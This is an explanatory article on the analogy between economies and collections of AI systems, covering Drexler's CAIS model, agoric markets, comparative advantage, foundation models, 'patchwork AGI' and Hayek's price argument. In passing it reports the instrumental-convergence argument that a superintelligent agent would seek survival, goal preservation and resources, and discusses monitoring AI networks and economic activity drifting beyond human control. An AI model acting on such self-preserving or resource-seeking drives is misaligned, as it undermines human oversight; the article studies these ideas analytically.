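# The economy as an analogy for organising and coordinating advanced AI systems

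## What the analogy compares

The economic analogy for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treats a large collection of AI systems as an economy. In a human economy, millions of people and companies specialise, trade and adjust to one another without anyone directing the whole. Some researchers expect advanced AI to take that form. Others want to build it that way, and others use what economists know about markets to work out what could go wrong. Most of them are reacting against an older picture, in which advanced AI arrives as one very capable mind with one set of goals.

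### One agent or many services

The single-agent picture comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, the agent must be maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* lays out the reasoning of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that an agent far more intelligent than any human would try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, almost regardless of what it ultimately wanted, because those things help with nearly any goal. Bostrom also held that high intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. These two ideas led him to treat existential catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligent machine.

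Much practical safety work also assumes a single powerful system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists training on human feedback, written constitutions for models and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning among the methods that researchers developed with such a system in mind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the paper uses to mean a system able to do any task that humans routinely do.

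The best-known alternative comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report that the engineer Eric Drexler wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler notes that the rational agent began as an idealised human decision maker, so even a very abstract version of it still has a mind at its centre. Many capable systems have no such mind. A translation program could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology and still do nothing except turn one text into another.

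Drexler thinks defenders of the single-agent picture have an extraordinarily weak case if they reply that many rational systems working together amount to one big agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents. Two systems can also do opposed jobs, one proposing plans and the other criticising them, and a client is free to consult either one. Modelling the pair as a single entity leaves out that freedom. Drexler concedes that people could assemble services into a unitary agent, and that selection pressures might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. His argument shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, but it leaves open how often one will become an agent in practice.

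Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Elaborate services use narrower ones. The collection as a whole is generally intelligent because it includes the service of developing new services. When someone requests something that no existing system can do, other systems interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test a new system, look for flaws in it and monitor it after release. No single system has to be able to do everything, and the systems that develop new ones need not rewrite themselves. Agents such as self-driving cars are products in CAIS and have no special role in advancing AI. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to "general" in AGI.

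This vocabulary of clients, modules and interfaces comes from software engineering. The definition does not require services to pay one another or even to have budgets, so comparing them to an economy goes beyond the definition.

### The mapping

The analogy uses a few economic terms in their textbook sense. A *market* is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers exchange things by mutual consent. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) uses the example of fruit. A lone forager may find none, but once a produce market exists, people can count on finding fruit, perhaps confidently enough to open a pastry shop. A *price* is what the buyer must give for a unit of the good, and it also conveys information. If frost ruins the plums, they become more expensive and the pastry shop switches to apples, even if its owner never hears about the frost. *Opportunity cost* is the value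 of what one gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. An oven full of bread cannot bake tarts, so the value of the tarts is part of the cost of the bread. A *firm* is an organisation that coordinates work internally mostly by instruction. The shop's owner tells an assistant to knead the dough instead of auctioning the job. A *monopoly* is a sole seller. If only one mill within reach sells flour, the shop must pay the mill's price or stop baking.

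Rose Hadshar and TJ set out the mapping in 2022, in the opening post of the sequence *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*. They offered it to give readers an intuition for CAIS, and warned that such intuitions are imprecise.

| In the economy | In advanced AI |
|---|---|
| A firm | An AI service |
| A good that the firm sells | A task that the service completes |
| Final consumers | People |
| One firm that supplies everything, worldwide | One superintelligent agent |
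| A firm that acts against the public interest | A misaligned AI system |
| Governments | Services that validate, monitor and audit other services |

The fourth row matters most. No global monopoly supplies everything, because firms usually do better to specialise and buy in the rest. If the same holds for AI, one system that does everything would be as odd as such a monopoly. Whether it does hold is a large question about costs, and TJ and Rose say the answer might change at very high levels of intelligence.

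In this analogy, "monopoly" concerns how many systems share the work, not how many companies own them. A single company could run ten thousand specialised services, which would satisfy the analogy while leaving the company with a monopoly in the everyday sense. Drexler holds that his model is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. Anyone who finds CAIS reassuring because it sounds like dispersed power is therefore relying on an extra assumption.

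People want AI, like the economy, to serve human needs and preferences. The economy does this to some extent, but firms also sell things that buyers regret and spend heavily on shaping what buyers want. Drexler expects similar problems with AI services, some of which could be seductive or addictive.

People stand in a different relation to AI under each picture. If AI is an agent, the natural model is what economists call principal and agent: one party, the principal, gets another to act on its behalf, as a homeowner does with an estate agent, and worries about what the other will do unobserved. If AI is a set of services, the natural model is consumer and producer. The consumer worries about quality and price, and can go elsewhere. ("Agent" is an unlucky word in this field. The economist's agent is anyone who acts for someone else, while an AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many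 steps, through tools or messages, whether or not it serves anybody well.)

TJ and Rose were unsure that the distinction matters in theory, since at some level of abstraction each relationship may reduce to the other. Their caution looks right. A driver who takes a car to a garage is a consumer, free to choose another garage. But the driver usually cannot tell whether the brakes really needed replacing, and to that extent is also a principal relying on an agent. The option of leaving helps only when the customer can recognise bad work. Economic reasoning also applies to a single principal and a single agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the reward that a designer specifies for an AI system to a contract. Economists have long known that contracts cannot cover every case, and on this view the alignment problem is an example of that difficulty. TJ and Rose suggest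 that the distinction is useful in situations with many people and many AI systems at once, which a model of one principal and one agent describes badly.

### From 1988 to 2026

In 1988, about thirty years before the CAIS report, Drexler and Mark Miller published three papers on markets in software. The central one, *Markets and Computation*, introduced the *agoric system*, software whose parts own, price and trade computing resources. The name comes from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that the parallels were loose. They compared memory to land but said a raw material might be a better match, and they could not decide whether processor time was more like labour or fuel. They also listed differences, for instance that a program can multiply a specialised workforce almost instantly by copying it, and can cut it back without human anguish.

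A small literature followed. The bibliography of *Robot Markets* includes a 1992 paper by Carl Waldspurger and four colleagues on Spawn, "a distributed computational economy". *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1999) argued for markets among mobile software agents. Drexler wrote the CAIS material between 2016 and 2018 as a series of shared documents, largely in response to arguments within the AI safety community.

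Language models then made the subject practical, and several papers on it appeared in 2025. In July, Jordan argued that markets are themselves intelligent, and that the recent successes of machine learning had mostly involved large models built to act like a single coherent agent. In September, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In December, largely the same group proposed the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up that hypothesis in a design for the institutions of an agent economy, which includes monitoring for general capability both in single systems and across many.

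The traders in the analogy have become much more capable. Miller and Drexler asked whether the objects in a program were competent enough to take part in a market, and pointed to laboratory auctions in which human subjects could do little more than bid and accept. The agents in the 2025 papers can negotiate in ordinary language, and *Virtual Agent Economies* focuses more on the risk that they will transact too fast for people to follow.

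### Forecast, blueprint and guide to risk

Writers use the analogy in three ways, often within one paragraph. As a *forecast*, it is a claim about what advanced AI will look like if nobody makes a special effort to shape it. As a *blueprint*, it is a proposal to build markets for AI systems because markets do certain jobs well. As a *guide to risk*, it is a way to find problems among AI systems that resemble the known failures of economies. Each use needs different evidence, so showing that the analogy works for one does not show that it works for the others.

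The forecast would gain support if groups of agents routinely solved problems that no single member could solve, across a broad enough range of domains to count as general. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for this by tracking the hardest tasks that the best coalitions complete, how often new collaborations yield new abilities, and whether stable clusters form in the record of which agents talk to which. The test is a good one if the single member gets the same tools and computing budget as the group. In their example of a financial report, one agent coordinates, a second searches for news and filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. One strong model with all the same tools might write that report unaided, in which case splitting the work among four agents is convenient but isn't evidence of a new capability emerging from the group.

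Part of their case is also out of date. In late 2025 they could point out that most individual systems could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress does not undermine their other argument, that most jobs do not justify the price of the best model, and the forecast now depends mostly on that argument.

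An economic blueprint for AI systems has to be tested by specifying the rules of a market, running it with real systems, and comparing the result with a simpler scheme such as a central scheduler, counting the overhead of bidding and bookkeeping. *Virtual Agent Economies* sketches a market among robots that could be tested this way. One robot pays another to do a job that is closer to the second robot, and the second pays an online agent with a wider view to find out whether the offer is fair. An engineer can measure whether this works better than a central scheduler. Analogy cannot settle that question, and Miller and Drexler wrote that their own argument "cannot rest on analogy alone".

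Their paper also shows how much a blueprint can differ from a forecast. In one section, they explain why agoric systems did not exist in 1988 if they were such a good idea. A designer can coherently propose a system that nobody has built yet, but the absence of such systems would have been evidence against a forecast that they would emerge.

The reverse can also happen. Tomašev and colleagues forecast that an agent economy will emerge by accident and be highly *permeable*, meaning that events in it will easily affect the human economy and vice versa. They regard this as the default and want to avoid it. Their blueprint is for people to design the markets deliberately and partly insulate them, which they admit is hard because no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is.

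Drexler combines description and prescription more comfortably. He says that CAIS both describes how people build AI and prescribes how they should, and calls the match fortunate because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction their field is already taking. This advantage lasts only as long as the description is accurate. If developers came to find unitary agents cheaper or more useful, the prescription might still be wise, but commercial pressure would work against it. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* puts more emphasis on prescription. He presents it as conditional analysis that works backwards from good outcomes to what they would require, though he still maintains that AI development has kept moving in the direction he described.

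Using the analogy to identify risks doesn't require showing that an AI economy is the most likely future, because a danger can deserve attention even at modest odds. It does require a mechanism that carries over to AI systems. *Virtual Agent Economies* draws on the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. This is a strong case for transfer, because the traders were already programs and the suspected cause, fast systems reacting to one another, would also be present among AI agents. The scenario in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, is harder to support. It describes economic activity drifting away from human control until the two have no relation at all. This has never happened, because every past economy has needed people as workers and customers. History can therefore provide evidence for the parts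 of the argument, but no example of the outcome.

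## Specialisation: why there might be many AI systems instead of one

People who use the economy as a model for AI expect many systems partly because no company supplies everything. Economists explain much of this division of work by *comparative advantage*, the principle that a weaker producer can still do useful work alongside a rival who is better at every task. But the textbook version deals with people and countries, which can't be copied, whereas anyone with the software and enough chips can copy an AI system.

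### Comparative advantage, with and without copying

Suppose AI system A can do 12 code reviews or 6 translations in an hour, while system B can do 4 of either. A is better at both, but it gives up two reviews for every translation it does, while B gives up only one. B should therefore translate, because its opportunity cost is lower.

If each system splits its hour evenly between reviews and translations, together they produce 8 reviews and 5 translations. If B translates for the whole hour, and A spends ten minutes on a fifth translation and fifty on reviews, they produce 10 reviews and the same 5 translations. If A and B had different owners, both owners would gain from trading at any exchange rate between one and two reviews per translation.

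So far, we have assumed one A and one B, each with an hour to work. But an owner who wants more of A's work can start another copy, so the limit is the computing power, or compute, available to run the copies. We therefore need to know how much compute an hour of each system's work uses. Suppose an hour of B uses one unit of compute and produces 4 reviews or 4 translations.

| Compute for an hour of A | A's reviews per unit | A's translations per unit | Cheapest arrangement |
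|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 12 | 6 | A does both jobs |
| 2 units | 6 | 3 | A reviews, B translates |
| 5 units | 2.4 | 1.2 | B does both jobs |

In the first row, copies of A replace B entirely, although B's comparative advantage in translation has not changed. In the last row, B gets both jobs despite being slower at both.

In general, A should take a task when its speed relative to B's is greater than its cost relative to B's. A reviews three times as fast as B and translates one and a half times as fast, so it should do both tasks if it costs less than 1.5 times as much as B to run, and neither if it costs more than 3 times as much. Between those limits, A should review and B should translate. Comparative advantage determines how wide this range is, but output per unit of compute determines whether a given pair of systems falls inside it.

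With more tasks and more systems, each task goes to whichever system can complete it with the least compute. This is a fairly strong argument for variety, because a single system could take over all the work only if it used the least compute on every task, from spell-checking to proving theorems.

The textbook case of comparative advantage applies again when copies of a model are limited. Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A laboratory with a fixed allowance of such a model should save it for the work at which its other models are furthest behind. Quality can also change which system should do a task. If B's translations of contracts are too unreliable to use, its useful output on that task is zero, so B is not worth using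 for it at any price.

Many people use comparative advantage to argue that humans will always find work, however good AI becomes. The essay *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that economic models rest on simplifying assumptions, which may not hold in a future full of AI. One such assumption, that the supply of the stronger producer is fixed, clearly fails in the example above.

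### Economies of scope

So far the example counts only the cost of running A and B. Somebody also had to create them, and here the advantage may lie with breadth. *Economies of scope* are savings that arise when one producer makes several different things. If C(x, y) is the cost of making x units of one good and y of another, economies of scope exist when

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y).

A pastry shop that already pays for a counter and an assistant can add bread for little more than the cost of the bread. For AI, the big shared cost is training. If most of what a model learns to translate also helps it review code, a company that trains one model for each task pays for much of the same learning twice.

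The savings from using a specialist then have to cover the cost of making it. Let g be the cost per job of using an existing general model, s the lower cost per job of using a specialist, and F the cost of making the specialist. The savings cover F after F/(g − s) jobs. With g at 5 cents, s at 1 cent and F at $40,000, that takes a million jobs. If g falls to 2 cents, it takes four million. Cheaper general models therefore make specialists harder to justify unless the cost of making or running specialists falls as well.

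### Drexler's case for composed services

Drexler argues that customers want particular services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. Military and economic competition reward whoever supplies those services, and he sees nothing in that competition that requires an agent with open-ended goals of its own. Because no particular service needs every competence, he finds the practical incentives to build one all-round agent surprisingly weak. He still thinks people will probably build one unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to.

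Drexler next argues from complexity. A single agent that could do everything would still have to contain the equivalent of all the services and whatever coordinates them. Combining these in one agent would hide the complexity without reducing it, and Drexler says the benefits of doing so are hard to see. His argument counts against the assumption that one big agent would be simpler to build. It does not show that one big agent would cost more, and shared learning may be a benefit he overlooked.

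Critics told Drexler that developing a wide range of separate systems would be expensive. He thinks engineers build broad systems by joining parts together, so it is misleading to imagine a universal system and then ask how to divide it. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, combines vision, planning, speech recognition and language interpretation. He also thinks learning can be divided by subject. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them in parallel, and he expects the same to hold for machines.

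His most striking evidence comes from a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all had the same design, but during training they specialised in different aspects of the text. Division of labour evidently helps even within a job that looks indivisible. But the experts were parts of one network and were trained together, so their success gives no reason to expect separate systems from separate suppliers.

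A customer facing thousands of narrow services would need a way to find the right one. Drexler proposes representing every task and service as a vector, a long list of numbers that acts as a position in a space. Training places services close to the tasks they do well. The system turns each request into a vector, looks up the nearest services and passes the work to them. Each service covers a region of the space, and broader services cover larger regions. For tasks that no service covers yet, Drexler imagines a backstop of slower, more expensive systems that train a new service on demand. The lookup was already feasible in 2019, and he points to Alibaba, which was using such a method to recommend products from among billions of items.

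If this works, it hardly matters how broad any single system's abilities are. But it can work only if the job is a recognisable task or can be divided into several.

### The foundation-model objection

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after a series of conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo accepted that AI services might replace people at most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that the services would stay separate, and gave writing his own post as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how CAIS would split that understanding among several services, or how a service that had it would work with another that wrote essays.

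Ngo accepted modular systems in general, but objected to modules whose roles and connections people must specify, or at least understand, because structures that networks learned were already outperforming structures that people designed. He noted that without such a requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging them is probably more efficient because of economies of scope.

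He summed up his objections as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Language models made it much less hypothetical that AI systems would share faculties. Developers train a *foundation model* once on very broad data, then adapt it to many uses. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's report neglected such models, and that they change the economics. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A hundred tasks then cost $100 trillion, and companies automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only $1.099 trillion, so many tasks would be automated at around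 the same time. Only a few companies could afford to train the base models, and a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it.

Drexler partly anticipated this, observing that when a fleet of self-driving cars learns centrally, the training cost per car falls in proportion to the number of cars. But he applied the point to copies that do similar work. He doubted that sharing would extend to very different tasks, because systems at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games, and he found it difficult to imagine what generalising across all human knowledge in a single system could mean. A month after his report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Those doubts have held up less well than anything else in his case for specialised services, and his argument for training each service separately depended heavily on them.

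Barnett still expected specialisation because general models cost more to run. After adapting one to a task, a company will therefore want to shrink it as far as the task allows. Translation might need only a small model, while an AI doing a chief executive's job might benefit from being as general as possible.

When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument from complexity, though not decisively. But he also noted that developers were adapting general models to particular roles through extra training and prompts, and argued that general ability makes such specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive case that one powerful,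 unified agent would be more valuable.

This reply supports the case for specialised *roles* more than for specialised *systems*. A prompt that turns a general model into a medical assistant is easy to write and may improve the work, but the assistant still runs on the same large network at the same price per word. Saving compute is a reason to keep a separate model only if that model is smaller or more efficient.

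Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a different pressure towards a single system. It mainly argues against keeping AI as a tool that advises while people act. If a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading decision, removing all the other delay at most doubles the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human partners at first added a great deal. By around 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit. A weaker partner can make the result worse, a possibility that the calculation about reviews and translations leaves out.

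Most of this counts against putting people between the steps, and has little bearing on how many systems there will be. A trading program, for example, can act by itself and still only trade. The part of the essay that does bear on the number is Gwern's argument that a program can achieve more when it can model and control more of the layers between itself and the outside world, such as which data it learns from and how long it computes. A program that hands half a job to an independent service gives up some of that control. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose not to act. But that claim is about ability, and a buyer who wants ten thousand routine translations cares about cost.

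Foundation models also make it harder to say what counts as one system. Under Barnett's post, a commenter argued that the copies of GPT-4 share their values and memories and have no internal factions, so they are much closer to a single agent than CAIS had forecast. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service and that its copies were not coordinating towards any long-term goal. The commenter has a point economically, because identical copies have identical opportunity costs, so none has a comparative advantage over another. They can still gain from working in parallel or from holding different information.

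### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues knew about language models when they wrote, and they still expect many systems. Their patchwork hypothesis rests mainly on cost, because most jobs do not justify the price of a frontier model and businesses often buy something cheaper that is good enough. That demand supports many specialised agents, along with routers that send each job to a suitable one. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, they suggest, custom models may still be slightly cheaper. But that small saving may not cover the cost of making the custom model, finding it and checking its work.

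The paper also attributes specialisation to *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies it with tools, instructions and a fixed order of steps. Scaffolding for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so agents that share a base model can specialise in different fields. Where agents differ only in their tools, as they mostly do in the paper's example of the financial report, a developer can easily remove the difference. Differences in access should last longer. A hospital may refuse to give an outside agent, however capable, access to its records, and anyone who needs an answer from those records will then have to use the hospital's own agent.

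How dense the network becomes depends on the transaction costs of connecting agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent lower these costs by letting agents discover tools and call on one another. If these costs stay high, the network stays sparse and general capability arrives later. If they fall close to zero, the authors fear that the network could grow complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. General capability could also arrive abruptly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task and assembles the results. Ngo argued in 2019 that an overseer needs broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long plans if it is to combine services for arbitrary tasks, so the overseer itself may have the generality that the separate services lack.

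Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could also emerge without an orchestrator, as agents borrow or buy skills from each other. People might supply some of the skills the agents lack. If a network of agents set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs or physical work, the authors would count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

They admit that there may be no clear moment of arrival, and suggest that monitors track growth rates as well as thresholds. One sign they propose is the difficulty of the hardest task that any coalition of agents can complete. This is hard to interpret because it will rise whenever the individual models improve. Measuring how much better the coalition performs than its best member would be more informative.

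### Prices and test results in 2026

The strongest models of 2026 are generalists. In September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its Intelligence Index. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the current version of the index combines nine tests, ranging from office work and document reading to programming and science.

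The two models also had the same list price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Yet Astra cost about 40% as much per task as the other model on the Intelligence Index. On a separate index for coding agents it cost about 60% as much, which Artificial Analysis attributes to Astra using fewer tokens than any other agent tested. Price per token is like an hourly wage, in that the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, or how many hours the worker takes.

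OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4 and $20, scored 6 points lower on the overall index. It did much better on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over 100 long professional documents that gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis recorded scores of 33.2% for Astra, 28.2% for Sol and 26.2% for Fable 5.1. Sol's two-point lead over Fable may be noise on a test of this size, but even a tie would make Sol the better buy for such work, provided it doesn't use far more tokens. The models' relative strengths vary from task to task, as A's and B's did, though neither Sol nor Fable is a document specialist.

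Anthropic's range follows the same pattern. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls Claude Opus 5 a "workhorse for everyday use" and says it is cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Opus 5 is still a general model that accepts text and images.

Buyers do have good reason not to use the most expensive model for everything, as the patchwork paper argued. But the visible division of labour is mostly by price and difficulty, among general models that often come from the same company. It looks more like senior and junior staff than like a baker and a miller. This evidence may miss many specialised models, since a public ranking of general models would not include a small model that a bank had tuned to read its own forms. Falling prices for general models make it harder for such specialised models to compete, however.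 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement sets the price at $8 and $40, a fifth below that of Fable 5.1.

Even splitting work between just two models, one cheap and one strong, saves money only if the cheap model succeeds often enough to cover the cost of trying it and checking its answers. Suppose a company tries the cheap model first at a cost of s, checks the answer at a cost of v, and sends failures to the strong model at a cost of g. If the cheap model succeeds with probability p, the average cost is s + v + (1 − p)g. This is cheaper than using the strong model for everything only if p is greater than (s + v)/g. If s is 40 cents, v is 10 cents and g is a dollar, the cheap model has to succeed more than half the time. If checking costs 60 cents instead, the arrangement can never save money.

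Prices now encourage a form of specialisation even among copies of the same model. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed and stored, and Axios reported that Anthropic cut this charge by 75% with Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens of stored text, one-fortieth of the price of fresh input. Reading 500,000 tokens of a company's code costs $4 the first time and 10 cents each time after that. It is therefore cheaper to send the next question about that code to an agent already working from the stored text, much as an office gives a follow-up query to whoever has read the file.

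## Prices: how a market uses knowledge that no one holds in full

When many AI systems share work, there has to be a way to decide which system gets the next hour of computing, and for which job. The case for using prices starts from the claim that nobody ever has a complete list of the jobs, the systems and the chips. Someone with that list could, in principle, calculate the best allocation without prices.

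### Hayek's argument

The classic statement of that claim is economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The paper was part of a long dispute about whether a socialist economy could manage without market prices. Hayek argued that the facts about resources, techniques and preferences never come together in one mind. If they did, he granted, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. Many of these facts concern particular circumstances, such as a machine that is idle this week or surplus stock that could cover a shortage. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers.

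A central office has trouble collecting knowledge of this kind. It works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, although those differences may matter a great deal for a given decision. The facts also keep changing. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions, because only they will learn of a change in time to use it.

But people on the spot know little about the rest of the economy, where almost anything might affect what they should do. Hayek answers that they need to know only how scarce the things they use have become relative to one another, not why. The pastry shop's owner, for example, could switch from plums to apples without hearing about the frost. Hayek's own example was tin. When tin becomes more expensive, for whatever reason, some users switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn, and the adjustment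 spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes.

Hayek added that even a single planner with all the data would need something like prices to avoid reworking the entire plan after every small change. The planner would give each resource a number recording how much the rest of the plan depended on it, and consult those numbers instead.

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler turned this into a rule that a simple program could follow: sell your product for more than your inputs cost. Suppose a translation service charges 10 credits for a job and spends 6 on computing and 3 on access to a specialist dictionary. It turns inputs that cost 9 into something worth at least 10 to the customer. If an urgent project elsewhere then raises the cost of the computing to 8, the job costs 11 and the service should decline it. The computing goes to the urgent project, although the service has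 no information about that project except the price.

The rule works well only when prices are close to the cost of supply. Suppose the dictionary costs its owner almost nothing to supply, but the owner can charge 3 credits because nobody else sells one. Then the job would have used only about 8 credits' worth of resources, and the service has declined work that was worth doing.

### Processor time by auction, memory for rent

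Operating systems in 1988 mostly shared out a computer's resources by fixed rules. Round-robin scheduling, for example, gives each running process a turn on the processor. Miller and Drexler pointed out that a program could therefore take time away from other programs just by starting more processes. The rule also doesn't account for how urgent each job is.

Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, proposes to auction each slice of processor time. The highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder does best by bidding what the slice is worth to it, and gains nothing by guessing the other bids. If winners paid their own bids, each bidder would have a reason to guess what the others were offering and bid slightly more.

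A program must be running to raise its bid, but a program that keeps losing never runs. Drexler and Miller compared this to selling wake-up pills to people who are asleep. Their solution was an "escalator", on which a program can enter a bid at zero and have it rise automatically at a fixed rate until it wins. If slices sell for a steady 10 credits and the bid rises by 2 credits per slice, the program gets about one slice in five. If the bid rises by 5, the program gets every second slice. When prices fluctuate, the faster escalator also costs more per slice on average, because slowly rising bids tend to win when the price is low. If every program starts at zero on the same escalator, the auction turns back into round-robin scheduling.

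Programs would rent memory from a landlord, at a price set by the highest unsuccessful bid. A program that others use can pay its rent from the fees it charges them. One that nobody uses runs out of money, and the landlord evicts it. This replaces garbage collection, the clearing away of data that no longer serves any purpose. It also handles a case that is hard for ordinary methods, in which three companies' computers each hold an object that refers to the next one, in a ring, and nothing outside the ring uses any of them. Each company keeps its object because something still refers to it. If the objects must pay rent, the ring as a whole has no income and runs out of money.

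Rent works less well for a program that several others will rarely need but would do badly without. Each of them has an incentive to leave its upkeep to the others, which is the free-rider problem. *Incentive Engineering* suggests repaying contributors from later usage fees. That scheme has to handle clients that might misstate how often they expect to use the program, either to pay less or to collect more.

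The customer who wanted the work done ultimately pays for it. Each request comes with access to an expense account, which the receiving program uses to pay its costs and shares with any other program whose help it needs. The customer can cap the bill by limiting the sum in the account. If the customer also owns the computer, the money returns to them, but the bookkeeping still gives them a set of prices.

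Miller and Drexler used caching to show what those prices are good for. A program that has calculated something can store the result, or throw it away and calculate it again when someone next asks. It should store the result if

price of the memory per hour < requests per hour × cost of recomputing.

Say the program gets 2 requests an hour, and recomputing the result costs 2 credits each time. Without storage, it spends 4 credits an hour. If the memory costs 3 credits an hour, storing the result saves 1 credit an hour. If the memory costs 5, storing loses 1 credit an hour, and the program should free the space for something else. Suppose processor time then becomes more expensive, and each recomputation costs 3 credits. The program would now spend 6 credits an hour without storage, so storing the result saves 1 credit an hour even when the memory costs 5.

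This illustrates Hayek's argument on a very small scale. The program combines a local fact, how often requests arrive, with prices that reflect demand from programs it has never interacted with. The formula leaves out the cost of keeping accounts and making the decision, which would exceed any saving if the result were small enough.

### Could a capable AI plan centrally?

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, was one of Hayek's main opponents. In the 1930s, he proposed that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. About thirty years later, he thought even this was unnecessary, because planners could put the equations into an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. He now saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, slow and prone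 to swings that enriched some people and impoverished others.

Lange still saw a use for markets where a problem was too big for any computer, and he expected planners to check their forecasts against real sales. But he thought markets were a poor guide to long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions. For example, people wanted television sets only after there was a television industry.

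A very capable AI seems to be what Lange needed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how much computing a full plan would take. It starts with linear programming, which finds the best plan when inputs and outputs grow in proportion. With the best methods Shalizi knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long.

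The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A plan also has to distinguish a winter coat in Moscow from the same coat in Smolensk, so with a thousand locations it has 12 billion variables. If a computer could solve the 12-million-variable problem in one second, as Shalizi generously assumed, the full plan would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time. Calculating only the prices, which was Lange's earlier idea, doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knew that was just as hard as calculating the plan.

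The thousand-year figure is the weakest part of this argument. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the same calculation in a year, and speedups that large have happened before. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, thanks to better computers and algorithms.

A more durable reply is that the economy grows harder to plan as computers improve. Miller and Drexler made a version of this point about computers themselves, which they expected to become so varied and densely connected that no fixed set of rules could manage them well. Knowledge of what each program needed would also be spread among thousands of programmers. An AI planner would face a similar problem, because the people and companies it plans for would have better AI too.

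Shalizi's exponent implies that each time the planner's computing speed doubles, it can handle only about 22% more variables in the same time. If everyone else uses the same doubling to create more than 22% more products, services and AI agents, the planner falls behind. But they might not create that many, and the planner might own most of the computing or find a faster algorithm. Shalizi knew of no algorithm whose computing time would grow only in proportion to the number of variables, but he did not rule one out.

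Trading can itself be a faster algorithm. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that agents who trade in pairs come close to a consistent set of prices in a time that grows only with the square of the number of variables. A problem a thousand times larger then takes a million times as long, instead of 30 billion times. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the order of the trades.

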